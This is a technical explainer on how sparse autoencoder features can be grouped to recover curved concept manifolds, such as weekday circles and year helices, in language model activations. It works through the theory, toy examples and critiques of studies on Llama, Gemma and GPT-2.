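# Finding manifolds in neural network activations by grouping sparse autoencoder features

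## Activations, sparse autoencoders and curved representations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. But some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In several models, the days of the week lie around a circle and temperatures lie along a curve. Researchers have tried to recover such shapes by sorting an SAE's directions into groups, without labels that name the concept in advance.

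### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one direction in that space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a sum. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and their directions are $v_1, v_2, \dots$, then the activation is

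$$x = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots$$

The linear representation hypothesis contains two claims, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they combine by addition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) disputed only the first. Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), arguing that addition is the more fundamental claim. He thought most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional concepts with little change, but that a failure of addition would reopen a huge number of questions. Methods that look for curved shapes in SAEs still assume that concepts combine by addition, but not that they are one-dimensional.

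A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that models store concepts along *almost* perpendicular directions, whose number can grow exponentially with $d$. This causes some interference, meaning that one active concept looks like faint traces of others. Interference does little harm when concepts are rare, because few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks with synthetic inputs,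 and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If a model stores concepts in superposition, nobody can read them off the individual numbers of an activation. Someone has to find the directions first. SAEs do this with ideas from sparse coding, a line of work that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace back to the 1990s. The form that most later work builds on is that of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. It has an encoder, which computes a strength $f_i$ for every SAE feature $i$:

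$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of all the strengths is the code, and most of its entries are zero. Training adjusts the parameters to make this loss small, on average over a great many activations:

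$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises firing, with weight $\lambda$. Each $d_i$ has length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, enforces this by rescaling the directions after every training batch.

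A small example makes the trade-off visible. Take activations with three numbers and an SAE with four features, whose decoder directions are

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0),\quad d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8),\quad d_3 = (0, 0.8, -0.6),\quad d_4 = (-0.8, 0.6, 0).$$

Suppose the rows of $W_e$ equal these directions, $b_d$ is zero, and every entry of $b_e$ is $-0.1$. For the activation $x = (2.1, 1.86, 2.48)$, the encoder computes 2.0, 3.0, $-0.1$ and about $-0.66$. ReLU sets the last two to zero, so the code is $(2, 3, 0, 0)$. The decoder then gives $2d_1 + 3d_2 = (2, 1.8, 2.4)$, slightly short of $x$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is 1.02, made up of 0.02 for the error and $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ for the penalty. Strengths of 2.1 and 3.1 would rebuild $x$ perfectly but raise the loss to 1.04. The penalty thus makes an SAE's strengths systematically too low.

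Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. Five ways of keeping the code sparse recur in the literature on manifolds:

- L1 is the penalty in the loss above. It is simple, but it shrinks every positive strength towards zero.
- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that it reconstructs better than the L1 version at the same sparsity.
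- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the budget to a whole batch, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the batch rule, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).
- JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a positive threshold, which, as *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) explains, the SAE learns during training.
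- Matryoshka arranges the features in nested groups of growing size, with the aim of learning a hierarchy of concepts.

The literature often uses "feature" for both a concept in the model and a unit of an SAE. The two don't always match, and much of the difficulty with curved representations comes from these mismatches.

### Concept manifolds

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature in a small SAE could split into several in a larger one. Their SAE with 512 features had one feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They speculated that concepts need not be one-dimensional, and that there could be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds". Some manifolds would have no unique description as a finite set of single directions, which might be why the features kept splitting.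 They did not test this idea.

A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved set of points on which a model represents the values of one concept. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since a single angle specifies a point on it, and embedding dimension two, since the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane.

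| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | Concept with roughly this shape in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | temperature, age |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | day of the week |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | year |
| Paraboloid (a bowl) | 2 | 3 | colour |

The last column comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026). They filled templates such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different values, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19, and plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points spread most. When they moved activations step by step along the shapes in these plots as the model ran, its predictions changed smoothly, so the shapes are probably more than an artefact of the plots.

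The names in the table are idealised. "Line" means a path with two ends, and if the path bends, its embedding dimension goes up while its intrinsic dimension stays at one. There is some reason to expect bending, because neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel vectors and, as Olah pointed out, a model may need to distinguish them more sharply than a plain circle or line would allow. Variation beyond the first few principal components that looks like noise could therefore be part of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues also admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

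### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

An activation usually represents several concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues therefore describe it as an additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose the model has manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_N$, and let $S$ be the small set of them that are active for a given token. Then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

The activation is a sum of points, one from each active manifold. At the end of "the meeting is on a Tuesday in March", the sum might include a point from a circle of days and a point from a circle of months. The point for the day would have the form $b + r\cos\theta\, u + r\sin\theta\, w$, where $b$ is the centre of the circle, $r$ is its radius, $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\theta$ is the angle for Tuesday.

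The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line that starts at zero. Each point on ray $i$ is then $s_i v_i$ with $s_i \geq 0$, and the sum becomes $x = \sum_{i \in S} s_i v_i$, the same equation as before. Superposition still occurs, now when the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than $d$. Llama-3.1-8B has room for 2,048 circles in mutually perpendicular planes, and a 2,049th would interfere with the others.

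Engels and colleagues had proposed a similar generalisation, which replaces the single directions with small matrices whose column spaces are nearly perpendicular. Olah's version adds the condition that a concept's intensity should act by scaling. Each point on the manifold then lies on its own ray, and the whole manifold can shrink to zero, so a circle around zero fills in to a disc as the intensity varies. Because each point has its own ray, much of the evidence for single directions is also compatible with manifolds. For example, a probe trained only to detect Tuesday will find a direction for Tuesday whether or not the other days form a circle with it.

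Bhalla and colleagues model networks as additive mixtures of manifolds because this lets them define precisely what an SAE ought to recover. They explicitly don't claim that real networks have this structure, and none of this establishes that they do.

### Why the methods group features instead of points

The obvious way to find a manifold would be to collect many activations and sort them into clusters. This is called subspace clustering, and it has a mature literature. A typical method writes each data point as a combination of a few other points, links it to those points, and splits the resulting graph into clusters. It assumes that every point belongs to exactly one subspace or manifold.

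That assumption fails in an additive mixture. The Tuesday-in-March activation lies on neither the circle of days nor the circle of months, because it is the sum of a point from each. Rebuilding it from other activations requires some that supply the Tuesday part and some that supply the March part, so the links run across both manifolds. The activation also has no correct label. At best, clustering would return up to 84 groups, one for each pairing of a day with a month, and none would be a manifold of days. Labelled experiments avoid the problem by holding the rest of the sentence nearly fixed, so that only one term of the sum varies much, but someone has to choose the concept beforehand.

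Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result about dictionaries made of landmark points, which rebuild an activation as a weighted average of landmarks. Each landmark encodes a combination of concepts. Suppose two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, every point on the second is at least $\delta$ from the origin, and the landmarks cover the combined data to within $\varepsilon$. Then every landmark is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ away from the first manifold, so no selection of landmarks can trace it.

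An ordinary SAE doesn't have this problem, because its reconstruction is a plain sum. One can choose a group $G$ of features, set all the others to zero, and keep what remains:

$$\hat{x}_G = \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

If a group $G$ contains all the features for days and nothing else, the partial reconstructions from $G$ will lie near the circle of days whatever the month. Excluding everything else is hard because many real SAE features respond to more than one thing. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call grouping features a workaround, though they also regard it as the best tool available until someone builds an SAE whose basic units are shapes.

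So the objects to sort are the SAE's features. The main pipelines differ a great deal in detail but follow the same four steps:

1. Compute an affinity for each pair of features, a number that says how strongly the two seem to belong together. It might be the angle between their decoder directions or a measure of how often they fire on the same token. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs.
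2. Form groups of features with high affinity, for example by dropping the weak links and keeping whatever stays connected.
3. Read off a shape. Run many activations through the SAE, compute the partial reconstruction for each group, discard the tokens on which no feature in the group fires, and look at the remaining points, usually with PCA.
4. Test the shape, since a cloud of points can look like a ring or a curve by accident. Engels and colleagues, whose method has this form, score each cloud by how hard it is to split into simpler parts.

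The choice of affinity in step 1 matters most, because a group of features that it fails to link never reaches the later steps. Which affinity works depends on how the SAE has divided the manifold. A few features may together reconstruct the whole manifold, or many features may each cover one region (tiling), sometimes with so much overlap that most are redundant (dilution).

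## How an autoencoder divides one manifold among many features

An SAE can reconstruct a manifold accurately in several ways, which differ in how many features represent the manifold and which of those features fire together. Low reconstruction error doesn't show which one the SAE has learned.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases. In compact capture, one small fixed group of features rebuilds every point. Let $k$ be the embedding dimension of a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ (as distinct from the budget of a TopK SAE, for which the literature uses the same letter). An SAE captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if some group $G$ of at most $k$ features satisfies

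$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in G} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The features in $G$ then work like coordinate axes. A step along the manifold changes their strengths, while the group stays the same.

In tiling, different features cover different regions. The comparison comes from neuroscience: each place cell in a rat's brain fires in one part of a room, and the rat's position can be read from which cells are active. Tiling has two forms:

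- Shattering: the regions hardly overlap, so only one feature or very few fire at each point. Moving along the manifold hands the activity from one feature to the next, and a bigger manifold needs more features, whatever its embedding dimension.
- Dilution: several features fire at each point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold. No group of $k$ features accounts for the whole, and the total is often about ten times $k$.

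*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its own work, places dilution between the other two cases because neighbouring points share some but not all of their features. Features also fire together in different patterns in the three cases, and methods based on couplings use these differences.

### A circle worked through

An SAE needs at least three features to cover a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, even though the circle's embedding dimension is two, because feature strengths can't be negative. Two directions with non-negative strengths reach only the wedge between them, which is always narrower than 180°, so they miss more than half of the circle. Three directions 120° apart cover the whole plane, since every point lies in the wedge between two of them.

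The same holds in higher dimensions, because non-negative combinations need at least $k+1$ directions to fill a $k$-dimensional space. Read literally, the definition therefore rules out precise compact capture of any manifold that surrounds the origin. Allowing $k+1$ features would fix this.

Suppose the SAE has $N$ evenly spaced directions and only the nearest one fires. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$ and the error is $\sin\varphi$. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where $\varphi = \pi/N$ and the error is $\sin(\pi/N)$. With seven directions, one for each weekday, the largest error is 0.43, which is large for a circle of radius 1. With twelve, one for each month, it is 0.26.

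If two neighbours can fire at once, the error is zero for any $N \ge 3$. With a gap of $\alpha = 2\pi/N$ between neighbours, the exact strengths are

$$\frac{\sin(\alpha - \varphi)}{\sin\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha},$$

and neither is negative. So three features are enough for perfect reconstruction, which raises the question of why an SAE would ever learn more. One reason is the L1 penalty on the total strength. That total is 1 when a point lies exactly on a direction and $1/\cos(\pi/N)$ halfway between two, so more directions make it smaller.

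| Directions | Worst error, one feature firing | Variance explained, one feature firing | Average total strength, two features firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 71% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 82% | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 94% | 1.07 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 98% | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 99% | 1.01 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 features on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. The SAEs could slightly reduce their loss by tiling the circle with features that fire more rarely. The last column suggests why the gain is slight. With perfect reconstruction, going from 4 to 8 features reduces the penalty by about 17%, and going from 8 to 24 reduces it by less than 5%.

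The result may depend on the circle being hollow. According to a *manifold SAE research proposal* that builds on this work, when the same experiments also varied the distance from the origin, the SAEs tended to learn a few features that roughly span the plane. This is probably because a ReLU feature needs a threshold to fire only on a narrow arc, and points close to the origin fall below that threshold. With eight directions and neighbours firing in pairs, any point less than 0.71 from the origin would activate nothing. Real concepts may well vary in intensity, so SAEs may not tile them as finely as they tile a hollow circle.

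Moving the circle away from the origin changes the number of features needed again. If the centre moves within the plane to a distance of 2, the whole circle fits in a 60° wedge from the origin, so two features along the edges of the wedge rebuild it exactly, and the definition's limit of $k = 2$ works after all. If the centre instead moves perpendicular to the plane, the points span three dimensions and the SAE needs three features, which can all fire at nearly every point. The decoder's own offset $b_d$ could supply the centre and save a feature, but $b_d$ is the same for every activation, so this only works for a manifold that is always active. It would not work for the days of the week, because most sentences don't mention one.

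An offset also changes the angles between features. If a circle is centred at the origin, the vectors to opposite points have a cosine of $-1$. If a circle of radius 1 is shifted 2 units perpendicular to its plane, the cosine becomes 0.6, so features for opposite days would count as rather similar under a method that compares directions.

### When low error guarantees compact capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem that gives conditions for compact capture. It relies on a measure of how much the decoder directions resemble each other. A dictionary is $\mu$-incoherent if

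$$|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \mu \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

Suppose that $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a $k$-dimensional flat space, that some group $G$ of exactly $k$ decoder directions spans that space once the SAE's offset has absorbed the centre, and that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the full reconstruction is within $\eta$ of every point on the manifold, then the partial reconstruction from $G$ is within $C\eta$, where $C$ depends only on $\mu$ and $k$. If the directions are different enough, no other small set of features can replace the group, so a good reconstruction has to use it. For a circle, $\mu$ must be below 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be at least 70.5° apart. For a helix or a sphere, the limit is 1/5, or 78.5°.

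The theorem covers an idealised decoder that takes its directions from a trained SAE but computes the strengths with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that repeatedly adds the direction that best fits the remaining error and then refits all the strengths. The proof needs a restriction like this because an SAE has more directions than dimensions, so many different codes produce the same activation, and a code can have zero error while putting most of its weight outside $G$. The key inequality in the proof therefore fails for arbitrary codes. It holds for codes with at most $k$ non-zero strengths, such as those that matching pursuit gives after $k$ steps. Trained SAEs usually allow many more than $k$ non-zero strengths, because they also have to represent everything else in the activation.

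Matching pursuit also allows negative strengths, so two directions can rebuild a centred circle in the theorem but not in an SAE. The theorem doesn't apply to an SAE that tiles a circle, because the three directions the SAE needs already violate the theorem's condition. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an inner product of at least 0.5 in absolute value, well above the limit of 1/3. Seven evenly spaced directions exceed the limit by more, with absolute inner products of 0.62 between neighbours and 0.90 between directions that nearly oppose each other.

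The strengths a trained encoder computes can also differ from the best ones, because it has to compute every strength in a single pass, without refitting. Bhalla and colleagues call this difference the amortisation gap. For example, suppose eight features have directions spaced around the circle, and each is tuned to fire at strength 1 on its own direction and 0 on its neighbours'. Halfway between two directions, both features fire at 0.74, where the exact answer is 0.54, and the rebuilt point lands 1.37 from the origin instead of 1. Without thresholds the encoder can be exact, but then four of the eight features fire at almost every point. This is a small case of dilution, and it suggests that the encoder's simplicity may be part of why real SAEs use overlapping features.

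### A benchmark with known manifolds

To see which case arises in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark with known manifolds. It has 48 manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They centred each manifold, rescaled it so that no type would dominate the loss, and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample is a sum of points from four manifolds picked at random, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such samples, using budgets of 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25.

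Their main measure is restricted $R^2$. For one manifold, take the samples in which it is active, and pick $n$ decoder directions greedily, each time choosing the one that explains most of what remains of the manifold's true contribution. Then compute the partial reconstruction from those features. If $m_j$ is the true contribution in sample $j$, $\hat{m}_j$ the partial reconstruction and $\bar{m}$ the average of the true contributions, the score is

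$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat{m}_j\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar{m}\|^2}.$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Bhalla and colleagues vary $n$ from two below the embedding dimension to two above it and treat a score near 1 at $n = k$ as compact capture.

The circle shows two problems with this reading. First, two features with non-negative strengths can rebuild at most about half of a centred circle exactly. On the rest they lose half of the variance on average, so their score can't exceed 0.75 however well the SAE is organised. Second, four features that fire strictly one at a time already score 0.82, and $n = 4$ is within the range tested. A high score near $n = k$ therefore shows that the SAE uses few features for a manifold, but those features could still be a few large tiles.

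The main result is that restricted $R^2$ peaks at a budget of about 4 and falls on both sides, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as a sweet spot for capture. But four manifolds are active in every sample, so a budget of 4 allows only one feature per manifold on average, and compact capture needs several features to fire together. The embedding dimensions of four random manifolds add up to 10.5 on average, so a budget of around 10 should be best for compact capture. The couplings between features, which Bhalla and colleagues also computed, fit that estimate better, with the clearest groups at budgets of roughly 8 to 16. Perhaps the SAEs with a budget of 4 scored highest because they divided each manifold into a few large tiles. The evidence for a decline below 4 is also thin, since the only smaller budget tested was 3, which is too small to give each active manifold its own feature.

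They report that SAEs pass through all three regimes as the budget grows, from shattering to capture to dilution. They track this with two further measures: how widely the points at which a feature fires are spread over the manifold, and how many features fire on at least 10% of the manifold's points. The second measure can miss features that tile a manifold. The SAE has 512 features for 48 manifolds, or about 10.7 each. If all of them tiled their manifolds evenly and fired one at a time, each would fire on about 9.4% of the points, and none would be counted. Dilution at high budgets seems the safer part of the finding, because it involves many features firing broadly, which this measure would detect.

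The benchmark also probably doesn't contain superposition as its paper defines it, which requires the embedding dimensions to add up to more than the dimension of the space. One manifold of each type takes 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 dimensions, so all 48, six of each type, take 126, and the space has 128. The manifolds still interfere, because randomly placed subspaces aren't perpendicular. But in principle a linear map could separate all 48 exactly, which isn't possible once there are more concepts than dimensions. Separating manifolds in a language model is probably harder.

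### Features on Llama's manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and all but the L1 SAEs had budgets or target sparsities of 64, 128 or 256. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, the threshold for the main analysis. The larger L1 SAE with the strongest penalty explained 96%, more than any other, which is odd because a stronger penalty should make reconstruction worse.

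They then repeated the greedy selection on manifolds such as colours, temperatures and years. The variance explained kept rising as they added features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude from this that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

I think that conclusion is probably right, but the plateau exaggerates how strong the case is.

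The curve is an average over manifolds and SAEs, so an SAE could capture a few manifolds compactly without the curve showing it. The embedding dimensions are those of idealised shapes, and a manifold with extra bends needs more features even when captured perfectly. Some prompts also varied in more than one way. The weekday prompts, for example, also mention a time of day, and any features for the time would add to the count.

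As more features are added to a reconstruction, it fills in the manifold patch by patch. On the temperature manifold, Goodfire shows a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end and another, for extreme heat, that fires at the other. These responses are further evidence that the features don't act as a fixed group of coordinate axes, because most features in such a group would be expected to respond over much of the range.

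For the manifold of years, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant features of each SAE against the date. The curves are smooth, local and overlapping, but they don't look like a row of place cells. In most SAEs, some features follow the last digit of the year, so each fires once every ten years, or about 20 times across the dataset's 199 years. Others carry information about the decade. Ten features for digits and about 20 for decades could identify every year, while one feature per year would take 199. Features for the same manifold can therefore have very different response curves, and a grouping method still has to put them together.

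For weekdays, the paper samples points from the three-dimensional space around the manifold, runs them through each SAE and colours each point by its strongest feature. The days fall into separate regions, but this should be interpreted with care because colouring by the strongest feature always produces separate regions, even when several features fire everywhere. For example, three directions that together capture a circle would still divide it into thirds.

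The regions also have different shapes in different SAEs. TopK SAEs divide the space by angle, while L1 SAEs separate the days with straight boundaries. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every type of SAE builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can detect. The Kempner Institute's summary of this work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, explains that the encoder projects its input onto a set of permitted codes. This set differs between types of SAE and shapes the region where each feature fires. The boundaries between tiles are therefore partly a product of the SAE, so we can't assume that the model itself has the same boundaries.

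### Ordered quantities in Gemma

The Llama results come from one layer of one model. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for tiling in two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features each. They followed up earlier work that had found features tiling a curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, position in a table and the order of magnitude of a number.

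They computed each feature's average strength at each value of the quantity and kept the 20 features whose averages varied most. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its strength only rose or only fell as the value increased. The counts below come from the layer with the most selective features.

| Quantity | Number of values | Selective, 2B | Selective, 9B | Monotonic, 2B | Monotonic, 9B |
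|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Indentation | 6 | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 9 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that features tile bracket depth cleanly, but tile indentation and table rows less cleanly. The features selective for indentation and table rows mostly respond to boundary values, such as no indentation or the first row. Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean tiling appears when the model can compute a quantity from the token itself, without combining information from many positions.

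The contrast is clear only in the smaller model. In Gemma-2-9B, table rows have more selective features than brackets do. The threshold may also favour some quantities over others. If the mean is taken over the values of the quantity, a feature that fires equally at only two neighbouring values meets the threshold for bracket depth, where its peak is 5.5 times its mean, but not for indentation, where its peak is exactly 3 times its mean.

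The bracket manifold itself is also open to doubt. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B point in nearly the same direction, and only the average for depth 0 is clearly different. A linear classifier trained to predict depth reached at least 99% accuracy on its training data but only 53–57% on new data across the models, compared with about 9% for guessing. Some of the apparent tiling may therefore reflect particular bracket characters more than depth.

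A large number of selective features does not establish that a concept has a coherent manifold. Orders of magnitude have as many selective features as table rows do in the larger model, and more in the smaller one, yet their response curves are erratic and Bassi and Tomar found no coherent manifold. Even clean curves would not show whether the SAE shatters or dilutes a manifold, because each curve averages over tokens, and two features with overlapping curves may fire on different tokens.

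## Clustering features by direction: the circles of days, months and years

The simplest affinity between two features is the angle between their decoder directions. Engels and colleagues introduced it in May 2024 and used it to find, without labels, circles of days, months and years in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They also proposed a definition of when a group should count as one multi-dimensional concept.

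### Irreducible representations

A two-dimensional plot doesn't have to show a two-dimensional concept, because it might combine two simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a representation $f$ reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split it into lower-dimensional parts,

$$Rf + c = (a, b),$$

that meet at least one of these conditions:

- Separable: $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are an example.
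- Mixture: $a$ and $b$ never occur together. Some of the points have $b = 0$, so they fill only a lower-dimensional space, and all the others lie elsewhere. This happens if a model gives each breed of dog its own perpendicular direction.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the representation is irreducible.

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is

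$$S(f) = \min_R I(a; b),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. A value near zero means that the representation is separable. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big).$$

In two dimensions, $v$ and $c$ define a line, and the index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around such a line. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high index suggests a mixture.

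The exact scores of four ideal shapes show why the definition needs both indices:

| Points spread evenly over | Separability index | Mixture index, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Irreducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thin circle | infinite | 22% | Yes |
| A filled square | 0 bits | 11% | No, separable |
| A cross of two equal lines | 1 bit | 52% | No, mixture |
| The seven corners of a heptagon | 1.95 bits | 29% | Not strictly |

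A point's horizontal position determines its vertical position up to sign on the circle, but gives no information about it on the square. The cross fails the mixture test because a band along one of its lines contains half of the points. The heptagon also fails the strict definition, since a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the points and misses the rest. But its scores are close enough to the circle's that the indices probably couldn't be used to tell the two apart, which matters for a concept with only seven values.

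Engels and colleagues could estimate the indices only for two-dimensional clouds. They tried 1,000 rotations, estimated the mutual information for each on a 40-by-40 grid, and found the best band by gradient descent. Neither index measures whether the points form a loop, though topological tests can check this directly.

### Grouping the decoder directions

The search follows the four general steps for grouping features and uses the cosine similarity between decoder directions as the affinity. For the open model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and took the connected components (sets of features joined by chains of links) as clusters. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which divides a graph using the eigenvectors of its similarity matrix, and set the number of clusters to 1,000.

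To rank the GPT-2 clusters, they applied PCA to each cluster's partial reconstructions and measured both indices on the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. They averaged the scores over the planes and sorted the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$.

A link at 0.5 is very unlikely to be an accident, because Mistral's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.016. The threshold still needs some care. Engels and colleagues found that all the features merged into one cluster when it was low enough, and that every feature ended up alone when it was high enough. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between, and changing the number of neighbours per feature had little effect on it.

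They also argued that different clusters should span nearly perpendicular spaces, because features in different clusters have low cosine similarity. That is reasonable for a very low threshold but not for 0.5. For example, six directions in one plane, at 0°, 50°, 120°, 170°, 240° and 290°, have gaps that alternate between 50° and 70°. A threshold of 0.5 links only those 50° apart, which gives three clusters that all span the same plane.

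### Whether sparsity makes directions similar

This method can find a circle only if the SAE has learned several similar directions for it. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparsity penalty leads to this. If only two features span the circle, both have to fire at most points, which raises the penalty. A large SAE can lower the penalty by learning many directions in the plane, so that fewer features need to fire at each point. The directions are then close together and stay linked.

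Their toy experiments fit this account. An SAE with two features, trained on a single circle, shifted its offset $b_d$ so that it could use both features at every point. An SAE with ten features spread them around the circle and used only some of them at each point. In another test, each data point came from one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and spectral clustering sorted the features by plane perfectly. But this was an easy problem, because no point combined the two circles and the algorithm was set to form two clusters.

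The argument requires at least seven directions, because neighbours evenly spaced on a centred circle are $360°/N$ apart, and their cosine exceeds 0.5 only if that angle is below 60°. With six, the cosine is exactly 0.5, so slightly uneven spacing can break up the group. With five, it is 0.31 and the method finds nothing. Yet an SAE can reconstruct the circle with three directions, and adding more lowers the L1 penalty only slightly.

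A shared component makes linking easier. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and its centre lies a distance $h$ from the origin, perpendicular to its plane. Features that point at two of its points, separated by an angle $\alpha$ around the circle, have cosine

$$\frac{h^2 + \cos\alpha}{h^2 + 1}.$$

Four evenly spaced features then reach the threshold at $h = 1$, and three at $h = 1.41$. This probably helps clustering find the circles in GPT-2. Their first principal component is an intensity that changes the radius, and Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as a cone, in which all the directions share the component along its axis. A circle centred on the origin would be harder to find.

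Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, made part of the sparsity argument rigorous. If an SAE may use only $k$ features for a representation that spans $d$ dimensions, with $k < d$, then to rebuild every point at distance $t$ from the origin to within $\varepsilon$ it needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

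directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. This assumes that the points fill some patch of the sphere of radius $t$. For a circle and one active feature, halving the error doubles this minimum. Once the SAE can afford $d$ active features, however, $d$ perpendicular directions are enough, so a limited budget no longer explains the extra ones.

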